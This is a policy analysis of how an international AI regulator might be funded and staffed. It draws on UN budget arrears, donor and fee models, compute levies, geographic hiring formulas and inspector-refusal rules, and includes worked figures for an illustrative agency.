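Members can avoid paying for an activity without withholding contributions if they keep it out of the budget. World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024. In its Global Digital Compact, they agreed to create the UN's scientific panel and policy dialogue on AI. To begin carrying out the pact in 2025, the secretariat asked for $8.5 million, about 0.2 percent of the regular budget, and 33 new posts. Ten posts were for a new digital office and nearly all the others were for political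 and peacebuilding work.

The Assembly's budget advisers recommended only seven of the 23 posts outside the digital office and none of the ten inside it, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future* (2024). They supported making six existing digital posts permanent parts of the budget. They thought the UN could absorb costs related to the seven recommended posts "within existing resources", which means doing the new work with money meant for something else. The British and American delegates praised the pact in the same meeting. Governments can sincerely support a mandate and still not pay for it, partly because foreign ministries negotiate the commitments while finance ministries monitor the spending.

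Zero-growth budgeting applies the same pressure to a whole organisation. Under zero real growth, the budget rises with prices, so it buys the same amount each year. Under zero nominal growth, the cash sum stays the same and buys less as prices rise, as with the IAEA's frozen budget. Finance ministries like both because they make bills predictable and force a secretariat to drop outdated programmes. But even zero real growth would be tight for an AI regulator, since the number of models and chips to check keeps rising. If the illustrative agency needed $5 million for 20 more evaluators and its budget couldn't grow, it could pay for them by cancelling a third of its inspections.

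### The illustrative agency with 22 percent missing

Suppose the United States pays nothing for a year and the illustrative agency has a $20 million reserve. The other members pay $100 million by the end of April, another $30 million by the end of August, and the last $26 million evenly over the rest of the year. The agency spends its $200 million budget at a steady rate.

| End of | Dues received so far | Spending so far | Cash left, including the reserve |
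|---|---|---|---|
| April | $100 million | $66.7 million | $53.3 million |
| August | $130 million | $133.3 million | $16.7 million |
| September | $136.5 million | $150 million | $6.5 million |
| October | $143 million | $166.7 million | −$3.7 million |
| December | $156 million | $200 million | −$24 million |

The agency seems to have enough money in April but runs out in October. To finish the year without debts, it has to save $24 million. It can't easily cut salaries, security or rent at short notice, so the savings have to come from computing, model access and inspections, which cost $37.5 million over six months. If the agency acts on 1 July, it must cut 64 percent of that spending. If it waits until 1 October to see whether the United States pays, cancelling every remaining test and inspection would save only $18.8 million.

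The agency therefore has to make deep cuts before it knows whether it needs them. If the $44 million arrived in mid-September, as the American payment to the UN did, the agency would already have missed most of the summer's inspections. Any developer could also use the UN-style payment reports to work out when inspections were least likely.

A hiring freeze would save little. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, about 20 would leave between July and December, and their posts would be empty for three months on average. This would save $1.25 million. The agency also could not control who left, and staff with offers from AI companies could leave most easily.

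### What would help

A larger reserve works well for late payment. If the United States paid its full $44 million at the start of November, a reserve of $24 million would keep the illustrative agency running through October, and the payment would refill it. Building that reserve would require a one-time payment of about $1.7 million from Japan. Non-payment is harder to cover because it takes another $44 million each year. A very large reserve could also make the problem worse by letting the debtor and everyone else put off settling the dispute over the unpaid money. Pollard told the budget committee that earlier decisions to increase the UN's cash had proved insufficient.

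Payment plans suit members that want to pay but cannot pay everything at once. CERN agreed one with Greece. In the illustrative agency, a member with $3 million of arrears might pay $500,000 a year for six years on top of its current dues, and keep its vote as long as it met each instalment. Instalments also came up in UNCITRAL's talks on the investment advisory centre, as a way to help the least developed countries.

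A large state's plan to pay its arrears lasts only as long as the policy behind it. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 2011 after the agency admitted Palestine, and lost its vote there in 2013. It rejoined in 2023 with a plan to pay off more than $600 million in arrears over several years. In 2025 a new administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of 2026.

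A multi-year budget would give members fewer chances to make the agency's work conditional on concessions. If members approved three years of funding at once and allowed for price rises of 3.8 percent a year, the illustrative agency's three-year budget would be $623 million. The agency could then offer three-year contracts with more confidence, although members would still have to send the money each year. AI could change a lot in three years, so the treaty should let the agency reopen the computing budget without renegotiating the rest.

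The founding states could also delay the start until members had committed enough money. The negotiators of the advisory centre are considering minimum levels of both membership and contributions before its statute takes effect, according to UNCITRAL. If an AI regulator's treaty required members whose shares of the UN scale added up to 80 percent, either the United States or China could block it alone, because the other states add up to 78 percent without the United States and 79.996 percent without China. At 75 percent, the regulator could start if one of them stayed out, but not if both did. It would be safer to count only states that had deposited their first year's dues, since a state could join and then not pay.

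The last option is to suspend some of the regulator's services to members in arrears. The regulator could safely withhold training places, technical advice and the right to bid for its contracts. It should never suspend inspections, because a state with something to hide could then avoid them by not paying. Nor should it withhold warnings about dangerous models, because an accident in the debtor's territory could harm everyone. But training and advice matter most to poorer members, so this penalty has the same weakness as Article 19.

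Belfield's proposed chip agreement suggests a stronger sanction, which is to stop certifying a debtor state for imports of advanced chips. That would alarm most governments but not the United States, whose companies design many of those chips. The United States might care more if other countries required the regulator's approval before an AI model could go on sale. The regulator could then delay approvals for developers based in a state that was two years behind on its contributions, and those developers would have good reason to press their government to pay. This would punish companies for a debt they did not incur, so the treaty would need to give them plenty of notice.

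## Income from donors, company fees and endowments

An agency that cannot count on its members' dues will be tempted to look for money elsewhere. Governments may give more than they owe, companies may pay for audits, and foundations may offer money before the first dues are payable. Each payer can ask for something in return, and some can stop paying at any time.

### What dependence on gifts does

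More than 75 percent of the WHO's yearly budget comes from voluntary contributions, according to Curl. Members' mandatory dues, called assessed contributions, covered only 16 percent of the approved budget in 2020–2021. Members agreed in 2022 to raise these dues in steps to half of the core budget by 2030–2031 at the latest, according to the WHO.

WHO members have since approved two 20 percent rises in their dues, the second in May 2025 (Health Policy Watch, *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*). The second rise adds about $180 million over two years (Chakamba, 2025, *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*). If that is a fifth of the previous dues, the new dues come to about $1.08 billion, or 26 percent of the $4.2 billion core budget for 2026–2027. They would have been only 20 percent of the $5.3 billion first planned, so part of the increase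 in their share comes from the smaller budget. Two more rises of 20 percent would bring the share to 37 percent of a $4.2 billion budget by 2030–2031. To reach half, each of those rises would have to be about 39 percent.

Countries seem unlikely to pay more towards the World Health Organization (WHO), though the idea still has supporters. In November 2026 Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and a candidate to lead the WHO, said that countries must pay more and that the organization should reorder its spending instead of chasing replacement funds, according to CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* (2026).

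Governments find voluntary contributions easier to cut than mandatory ones. Germany's draft budget for 2027, for example, cuts global health funding sharply, while the country's assessed contribution to the WHO rises slightly (Sassmannshausen 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back*).

It is harder to prove that donors influence decisions. Curl mentions observers who felt that the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. They were guessing at the motive, and an agency might hesitate to offend a powerful member even if that member paid only its dues. But an AI regulator would quite often have to make decisions that upset the United States or China, and it would be better off if neither could respond by withdrawing voluntary contributions.

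The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on voluntary funding. In 2025 it spent 6.9 million Swiss francs and received 3.8 million. The IPCC (2026) projects that its cash will run out by the end of 2028, before it finishes its current round of reports, if contributions stay at that level and spending follows its plans. It has already left a junior post vacant to save money. By June 2026 the panel had received only 19 percent of its approved budget for the year, its deputy secretary said in a speech covered by PINA, a Pacific news agency. More may have arrived later, but even a repeat of 2025's total would cover only 43 percent of the 8.8 million francs it expected to spend in 2026.

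The IPCC's member governments also disagree over its budget, a problem that assessed contributions would not solve. In December 2026 they could agree on only a partial budget for 2027. Some had objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour a particular timetable for the next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Without any agreed budget, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had. A regulator's treaty should therefore keep the previous year's budget in force until members approve a new one, so that no state can stop inspections by refusing to agree on spending.

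### How the UN pays for its AI panel

When the UN General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel on AI, it asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources". The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also encourages states, companies, foundations and others to give money, provided the gifts are public.

The first report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund originating in technology wealth, as its funders. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from in-kind support. They add that this is not evidence of capture. They propose putting donors' money into a common pool or a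 protected fund, so that nobody can link one government's gift to a particular piece of work.

They also complain that the report concentrates on catastrophic risk, gives existing harms much less space, and doesn't explain how the panel chose its priorities. A donor seeking influence could probably affect those priorities more easily than get 40 scientists to change a finding, and a published list of donors would not reveal that influence.

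A month before the Assembly created the panel, the UN (2025) published options for financing AI capacity-building (helping countries acquire the computers, data and skills to use AI). The report does not deal with regulation. Its main proposal is a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, mostly from governments and philanthropies. Large technology platforms could add a voluntary 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. One inspiration is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, about $130 million a year, for Unitaid, a global health body.

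A regulator should not rely on donations like the platforms'. The companies could raise $200 million by applying the higher rate to $400 billion of transactions, but they could stop donating after an inspection they disliked. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI Now Comes the Hard Part* warns that technology companies that sponsor such funds could use their money to gain political influence or privileged access. That would be bad in a training programme and much worse in a regulator that decides whether its sponsors may release a model.

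A bond, another of the report's ideas, might suit a regulator better. Governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, and the organisation gets the cash at once. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding in its first five years this way. A new regulator could use a bond to buy secure buildings and its first chips. It should not use one for salaries, because they would still be due in later years, when the pledged money goes to the bondholders.

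### Keeping gifts away from core work

Curl proposes that an AI organisation should be able to perform its core functions even if donors withdrew every voluntary contribution. Gifts are acceptable for extras such as one-off reports.

Suppose donors give the illustrative agency $30 million a year on top of its $200 million regular budget. The agency passes the test if the gifts pay for training courses and studies, but fails if they replace half of the $60 million for computing and model access. An agency that passes in its first year can fail in its fifth, because finance ministries that see donors paying for computing have an excuse to freeze the regular budget, and the work gradually comes to depend on gifts. The secretariat should therefore repeat the test with every budget, by removing all the gifts and listing the treaty duties the agency could no longer carry out.

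Donors often earmark their gifts, restricting what the money can pay for. This adds work in fundraising and reporting, and can let a donor get around the members' decisions, for example by forbidding the use of its money in countries it has sanctioned. Curl recommends three safeguards that legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas has proposed: a minimum number of donors for each project, a cap on any one donor's share of a programme's budget, and a list of acceptable conditions fixed in advance. The list might allow a gift for vaccines, but not one that pays only for vaccines made in the donor's country. Similarly, an AI regulator could accept money for training biological evaluators, but should refuse money for testing only Chinese models.

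The cap on a single donor's share reduces a fund's income if it has one very large donor. By 31 August 2026 the UN climate secretariat had received $37.0 million in voluntary contributions for supplementary activities that year, according to UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026). Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $12.05 million of this, almost a third, and four private foundations together gave slightly more than all the governments and public bodies. A 25 percent cap would have limited Bloomberg Philanthropies to $8.3 million and reduced the fund's income by $3.7 million. An agency might reasonably accept a larger share from one donor for training courses, but it should keep the cap and accept the loss for any work related to a model's approval.

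### What companies could pay for audits

Some international organisations already earn part of their income. ISO, which publishes technical standards, received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on sales of standards, according to Curl. The International Telecommunication Union got 20.9 percent of its 2024 budget from publications, fees for radio filings and similar charges.

Curl suggests audit fees as a source of income for an AI organisation. Member states would pass laws requiring the 45 or so companies able to build their own foundation models (large general-purpose models) to undergo an audit. If each company paid about $200,000, the fees would bring in $9 million a year, which Curl rounds to $10 million. The fees would cover 4.5 percent of the illustrative budget, too little to replace one large member's dues.

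The $200,000 fee may not cover the audit, since it would pay for less than ten months of one employee's time at the illustrative agency's staff costs. Twenty cyber tests with 300 runs each would add about $1 million per model in computing costs. Companies could afford a higher fee. American listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million a year on the financial reporting that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires, according to Curl. If 45 AI companies paid that much, the agency would collect $99 million a year, or half its budget.

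At that level, a regulator starts to resemble the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU and gets roughly nine-tenths of its income from company fees. EU law sets the fees, so companies cannot negotiate them. The EMA also publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, as Tucker and colleagues point out. Its record shows that a regulator can depend on fees for decades and still reject products.

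Evidence on regulatory capture gives some reason for caution about company fees. Since 1992 drug companies in the United States have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return tries to meet deadlines for reviewing drugs. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the harm, if real, may have come more from haste than from favouritism. But the deadlines came out of negotiations over the fees, so paying them gave the companies a say in how the FDA worked.

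An experiment in Gujarat, India, offers better evidence on how to arrange payment. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the economists changed several things at once, the effect of payment alone is unknown, but an AI regulator could easily copy the whole arrangement. The treaty would set the fee, the company would pay it before the audit regardless of the result, and the agency would choose the evaluators.

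These rules would not solve the problem, peculiar to AI, that very few companies train the most capable models. Many drug companies pay the EMA, so it can rule against any one of them without risking much of its income. If five AI companies paid half of the illustrative agency's budget, each would contribute $20 million, more than the agency spends on inspection visits. Fee income would also fall when the agency restricted training. If it stopped new frontier training for a year, it would have fewer models to audit and would lose money just when it needed inspectors to enforce the halt. Fees are therefore safer as a supplement, at perhaps a tenth of the budget, with the regular budget covering any shortfall.

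### A levy on computing

An audit fee pays for a service, so it should be based on the cost of the audit. A levy is a charge on an activity, such as running or selling AI chips, and the proceeds can pay for anything the members approve. A levy could fund work that no company would order or pay for, such as a search for undeclared data centres.

A levy is in effect a tax, and an international organisation cannot tax companies, so each member would have to pass a law, collect the money and send it on. A government that withholds its dues could also withhold the levy. A levy therefore protects the agency better against governments that are short of money than against governments that are hostile to it.

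A charge on chip use could raise far more than fees. Suppose the 20 million chips in the invented example used earlier to divide contributions all run day and night. A charge of a tenth of a cent per chip-hour would raise $175 million a year, or $8.76 per chip. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so few companies would move a data centre to avoid the charge.

| Source of income | Assumption | Yearly income | Share of the illustrative budget |
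|---|---|---|---|
| Audit fee suggested by Curl | 45 companies at $200,000 | $9 million | 4.5% |
| Charges at the ITU's level | 20.9 percent of the budget | $41.8 million | 20.9% |
| Audit fee at the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley reporting | 45 companies at $2.2 million | $99 million | 49.5% |
| Levy on computing | 20 million chips at 0.1 cent per hour | $175 million | 88% |

Charging for chip-hours requires meters that can be trusted in every data centre. Charging the few manufacturers once, when they sell a chip, would be simpler. With a fee of 0.1 percent on a $31,000 chip, the agency would need sales of about 6.5 million chips a year to cover its whole budget. Its income would rise and fall with the chip market, so in a bad year for sales it could have too little money to inspect the millions of older chips.

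Either version would give the agency a financial interest in the growth of computing, which its treaty might require it to limit. The members can remove most of that interest by approving the budget first and using the levy to reduce their own dues. With a budget of $200 million, members would owe $25 million if the levy raised $175 million, and $100 million if it raised $100 million. The agency's income would be the same in both cases, and finance ministries would bear the risk of the levy raising less than expected.

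That would be a good bargain for most members, but probably not for the United States. American companies design many of the chips and run a large share of them, so they could pay much more than the $44 million their government would owe under the UN's scale.

### Start-up money and endowments

Philanthropy is most useful before the treaty takes effect, when members do not yet owe dues. A gift of $40 million over two years would let the illustrative agency employ 60 people at its usual cost of $250,000 each a year, and leave $10 million for secure rooms and equipment. They could draft inspection manuals and build the first tests, so that the agency could start work soon after the treaty took effect.

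Some of the philanthropists most interested in AI were early investors in AI companies, so a foundation's gift may come from someone who profits when a particular company does well. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN's AI panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. These ties do not prove that anyone shaped the panel's findings, but a regulator accused of similar conflicts would have to defend every approval it gave. The regulator should ask foundations to disclose their holdings in AI companies, refuse money from those with large holdings, and stop taking donations for its start-up costs before it judges its first model.

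An endowment protects an organisation from donors changing their minds, because it already has the money, which it invests, spending only part of the return. The endowment would have to be very large, however. If the illustrative agency spent 4 percent of it each year, it would need $5 billion to cover its budget, and the investments would have to earn nearly 8 percent a year to cover that spending and keep up with prices rising at 3.8 percent. Curl mentions the US Federal Reserve, which funds itself with interest from its own assets, but a central bank can create the money to buy those assets.

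A fully endowed regulator would also be hard to control, because members could not cut its budget if it became wasteful or abusive. Its investment managers would have to avoid AI and chip companies, which make up a large part of the world's stock markets, so that the agency did not own shares in the businesses it inspected.

A small endowment makes more sense, for example to fund the outside panel that hears objections to the agency's findings. If the panel cost $3 million a year, an endowment of $75 million would pay for it at the same 4 percent rate. Several foundations could together give that much, and neither they nor the members could cut off the panel's money after a ruling they disliked.

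## Hiring on merit from many countries

Governments that pay for an agency usually want it to employ their citizens. The UN Charter allows nationality to count in hiring but ranks it below merit. Article 101(3) makes "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the "paramount consideration" and also requires "due regard" for recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. A recruiter who follows the text hires the best candidate and considers nationality only when two candidates are about equally good.

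Article VII of the IAEA's statute has nearly the same rule, but it specifies "technical competence" and also requires due regard for members' contributions. An AI regulator should copy the word "technical" and leave out contributions, because a link between dues and jobs would be hard to remove from a treaty. It should also avoid a clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention that reserves inspectors' and other professional posts for citizens of member states. Under that clause, the regulator could not hire Americans for those posts unless the United States had joined.

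### How contributions become claims to jobs

The UN's members linked dues to jobs by resolution. Each state has a "desirable range", a minimum and maximum number of its citizens in a defined group of posts. According to the United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018), the range guides recruiters but does not reserve any particular post. Until 1962 the range depended only on a state's contributions. The General Assembly then added membership and population as factors. Since 1988 the formula has divided 40 percent of the posts equally among members, 5 percent by population and 55 percent by the scale of assessments.

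In an agency with *N* posts and *M* members, a state with a share *p* of the members' population and a share *r* of the contributions can expect this many posts:

*N* × (0.40/*M* + 0.05*p* + 0.55*r*)

With 400 posts and 193 members, the illustrative agency would divide 160 posts equally among members (0.83 each), 20 by population and 220 by contributions. Each member's range extends 15 percent above and below its share of posts, with a wider margin for small states. WHO's *Representation of developing countries in the Secretariat* (2003) expresses that margin as a percentage of all posts, so it is easy to apply to a smaller agency. The table uses WHO's percentages and rounds the ranges to whole people.

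| Member | Equal share | Population | Contributions | Expected posts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.83 | 0.84 | 48.40 | 50.1 | 43–58 |
| China | 0.83 | 3.44 | 44.01 | 48.3 | 41–56 |
| Japan | 0.83 | 0.30 | 15.25 | 16.4 | 14–19 |
| Germany | 0.83 | 0.20 | 12.52 | 13.6 | 12–16 |
| India | 0.83 | 3.56 | 2.43 | 6.8 | 6–8 |
| Bangladesh | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 1–2 |
| A very small state at the floor | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.8 | 1–2 |

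Dues account for almost all of the American claim to posts. Each percentage point on the scale costs a member $2 million a year and adds 2.2 expected posts, so China's latest increase alone would have added about ten. If a lower ceiling on dues cut the United States' share of the budget to 10 percent, it could expect about 24 posts instead of 50.

The formula gives small states a larger share of posts than their share of the budget. The United States and China would pay 42 percent of the budget and expect a quarter of the posts, while the 129 smallest payers would contribute 1.7 percent and expect at least 27 percent of the posts. If the agency divided posts by contributions alone, as WHO says the UN's food agency did in 2003, the United States could expect 88 posts.

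The figures also depend on which posts the agency counts. The UN counts only the professional and senior posts in its regular budget, and leaves out translators and other language staff. If the illustrative agency left out its 70 assistants, the American figure would fall to 41 and the Chinese one to 40.

States have argued about the formula for decades without changing its weights. Between 1991 and 2016 they discussed nine sets of options, including a 2004 proposal to give credit for supplying peacekeeping troops. They did agree to count more posts from January 2024. United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025) reports that this added 1,289 posts, an increase of about a third. The UN now recalculates the ranges every year and must review the system every five years. The African Group wants options for expanding the system further to be presented at the Assembly session that begins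 in September 2027, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026).

### Who is missing from the UN's staff

At the end of 2025, 65 percent of UN members were within their ranges, 12 percent were above, 13 percent were below and 10 percent had nobody in the counted posts, according to UN-Habitat's *Recruitment, equitable geographical distribution and gender parity* (2026). The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, notes that the number of states below their range fell from 37 to 25 in about five years, while the number with nobody in the counted posts fell only from 20 to 19.

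San Marino and China each count as one country in these totals, although the largest gaps are among some of the countries that pay the most. The next table gives the United Nations figures for October 2024.

| State | Citizens in counted posts | Range | Outside the range by |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 152 | 413–558 | 261 too few |
| Japan | 84 | 204–276 | 120 too few |
| United States | 435 | 543–734 | 108 too few |
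| Saudi Arabia | 5 | 36–54 | 31 too few |
| Spain | 111 | 61–83 | 28 too many |
| Italy | 161 | 87–117 | 44 too many |
| Kenya | 88 | 5–22 | 66 too many |

If the illustrative agency hired in the same pattern, it would employ about 15 Chinese citizens instead of 48, and 34 Americans instead of 50. A state can also fall further below its minimum without losing staff, if its dues rise or the UN counts more posts. China's higher dues from 2025 would raise its minimum from 413 to about 520 if the number of counted posts stayed the same. The American shortfall was only 20 at the end of 2022, before the UN began counting more posts.

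Unfilled jobs at the UN are part of the problem. In November 2024, 929 of the counted posts were vacant, and China, Japan, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates together needed 540 more people to reach their minimums. The cash crisis made those vacancies harder to fill.

Applicants' chances of selection also differ by region. Between 2019 and 2023, people from African states submitted 37.5 percent of applications for professional, senior and field jobs and got 24.7 percent of the places. Applicants from the Western European group, which also includes Canada and Australia, submitted 26.8 percent and got 39.8 percent. Differences in qualifications could explain some of this, but even among candidates whom hiring managers had recommended, 34 percent of the Western group got the job, compared with 26 percent of Africans. Managers may have been avoiding citizens of states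 already above their range, such as Kenya, or they may have preferred people with familiar careers. The published totals aren't detailed enough to show which.

An agency's location affects who works there. UN-Habitat has its headquarters in Nairobi, and half of its 343 staff are African. A regulator in Geneva or San Francisco would probably attract a very different staff, whatever its hiring formula.

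The UN's formula also ignores rank, so a junior statistician counts as much as the head of a department. Proposals in 2005 and 2010 to weight posts by salary were not adopted. *Ringfencing and the General Assembly* (Carver, 2023) examines how powerful states have come to treat some senior jobs as their own. French citizens have led UN peacekeeping since 1997, although the Assembly's general rule is that no one should succeed a compatriot in a senior post. In an AI regulator, the main post to protect would be the head of data-centre inspections. The treaty should make the Assembly's rule binding for that post, because a state that always filled it would gain more than from a dozen extra clerks.

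### Where the specialists are

AI researchers are far more concentrated in a few countries than the UN's formula allows for. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of those it ranked in the top fifth, 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China, but 47 percent had earned their first degree at a Chinese university and only 18 percent at an American one.

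Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counts 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe. China also relies less on foreign training for its researchers than it used to. In a 2025 study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of its researchers had never left China to study or work.

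The formula would therefore assign a quarter of the agency's posts to two countries where about 70 percent of the leading researchers work. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because the UN counts passports and not workplaces. A Chinese citizen at a laboratory in San Francisco would count towards China's 48 posts, so China could probably fill them several times over. (Beijing might not regard such a person as one of its own, and Washington might still object to them inspecting American models.)

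The formula would leave about 113 of the illustrative agency's 150 or so technical specialist posts for the other 191 members. Filling them doesn't seem impossible. Britain, Canada, France, India, Israel, Singapore and South Korea all have strong AI researchers, and many more countries have network engineers, auditors and people who can read a power meter. People who have trained a frontier model or tested one for sabotage are scarcer, and most of them work for a few companies in very few countries.

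For those jobs, the argument that quotas lower quality is hard to dismiss. Suppose the agency needs a sabotage evaluator and the best three candidates are all American. If it has to hire someone of another nationality, its tests get worse, and wrongly declaring an AI system safe could do more damage than having a geographically unbalanced staff. The UN's ranges are less strict than a quota, but managers may treat them as quotas if their performance reviews include a geographical target.

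There is little evidence on how much quality suffers when an organization must hire from many countries. Samir Sanbar, a former official who served under five secretaries-general, told Inter Press Service that the UN had distinguished department heads from Britain and France, and others from Brazil, Sri Lanka and India. His examples show that a wide search can find excellent people, but they don't show what happens when a recruiter must take a weaker candidate.

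Defenders of wide recruitment reply that other countries would not believe a staff of Americans and Chinese, however technically skilled. If the agency reported that a model could not help anyone build a virus, Brazil or Indonesia would have no practical way to check, so they would have to trust the evaluators and would have good reason to ask who they were.

Recruiting widely also has a practical advantage, because an agency that hired mostly from the two AI superpowers would have the fewest people available for the inspections that mattered most. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, bars citizens of the inspected state and of the state that requested the inspection from joining the inspection team. Suppose an AI regulator with 100 inspectors adopted that rule and China requested an inspection in the United States. About 75 inspectors could go if the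 agency had hired in the formula's proportions, but only 30 could if it had hired from the two countries in the proportions that MacroPolo found.

I expect a cap on any one country's share of the staff to bring most of the benefit of a hiring formula covering all 193 members, with less loss of quality, because trust depends on no country dominating the staff.

The treaty could, for example, limit any one nationality to 15 percent of the technical posts. Hiring at least one person from every member would allocate 193 of the agency's 330 professional posts by nationality before the agency considered what skills it needed.

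### How the UN chose its AI panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI is the best recent test of whether an international body can find AI experts from many countries. Its open call ran until 31 October 2025. According to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the call invited specialists in machine learning, generative AI, robotics, AI safety, applications such as health and climate, ethics, governance and risk assessment. The position lasts three years and is unpaid, according to Sorbonne University's *Open Call for candidates*.

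More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats, about 65 per seat, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). Guterres recommended his 40 on 4 February 2026. They come from 37 countries, according to the list published by IISD (2026). China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the panel's founding resolution allows per nationality. Eight members come from African states, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda.

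The members come from many fields as well as many countries. Balaraman Ravindran heads a data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, Sonia Livingstone studies media literacy and children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, and Maria Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. That mix suits a panel that assesses AI's effects on society, but a regulator would need far more technical experts like Ravindran.

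The General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote. The United States and Paraguay cast the two votes against. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the United States, which had asked for the vote, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Although the United States objected to the panel's existence, two Americans were among the experts appointed.

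Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Tunisia also abstained. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote, and Mexico praised the list's balance of disciplines and regions. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

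The UN had no trouble attracting candidates for its panel, and geographical balance helped to win over most governments. But the panel's members keep their normal jobs and do not have to inspect data centres. A regulator could not assume that one in 65 applicants for a full-time inspector's post would be as good as the panel's members. Its conference should also have no role in staff appointments, because if 193 governments voted on a list of inspectors, one disputed name could delay all the others.

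### When a state refuses an inspector

A state can usually refuse to admit an inspector even after an agency has hired that person. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency must give the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications and get its consent. If the state refuses or later withdraws its consent, the agency must propose someone else. The agency's director general can refer repeated refusals to the board of governors.

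States have understandable reasons to want the right to reject individual inspectors, who may have worked for a rival's intelligence service or a competing company. But Iran's record shows how a state can use this right against an agency. In 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, Iran barred 38 IAEA inspectors. In September 2023 it withdrew its consent for several more, after the United States, Britain, France and Germany had criticised it at the agency's board. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors assigned to it, including experts on uranium enrichment. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed this.

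Iran's dispute with the IAEA in 2026 is about which sites inspectors can visit more than who the inspectors are, so changing their nationalities would not resolve it. In June a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry said there were no plans for the IAEA to inspect nuclear facilities damaged in the previous year's war, a day after the American vice-president had said inspectors would return, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear* (2026). In November Iran again blamed its attackers for disrupting monitoring, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

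The Chemical Weapons Convention has better rules for refusing individual inspectors. A state has 30 days to object to a name on the list of inspectors, and silence counts as consent. It cannot remove anyone from the team after it learns that an inspection is coming. An AI regulator needs both rules, because otherwise a host state with 24 hours to provide access could use that time to argue about who is on the team.

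The treaty could also limit the number of refusals. The limit should apply within each speciality, so that a state could refuse, for example, one log analyst in five. If the United States could instead refuse any 20 of 100 inspectors, it could exclude all 12 Chinese citizens whom the formula would put on the list. That would matter little if the agency never sent them to America anyway, but the United States could also refuse the only five people able to analyse a training log, which would matter much more.

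### Visas, clearances and export controls

An inspector may have a state's consent but still be unable to enter without a visa. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to give inspectors multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days. An AI treaty should require the same, since nobody can arrange a visa after a challenge inspection has begun. The country that hosts the headquarters can also keep people out. The United States has a treaty duty to admit people with business at the UN, but in 2025 it denied visas to Palestinian officials before the General Assembly's annual meeting.

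Security clearance is harder to share between countries. The United States clears only its own citizens, with narrow exceptions, and other states have similar restrictions. The regulator would need its own system for deciding who may handle model files, and members would have to accept its decisions. But it would have no police or intelligence records, so it would have to ask a candidate's home government for information. That government could send a damaging report to block a critic, or send nothing. The United States screened Americans for UN jobs on grounds of loyalty from 1953 until a federal court ruled against the programme in 1986. The regulator should therefore treat a government's report as evidence, let the candidate answer it, and make the final decision itself.

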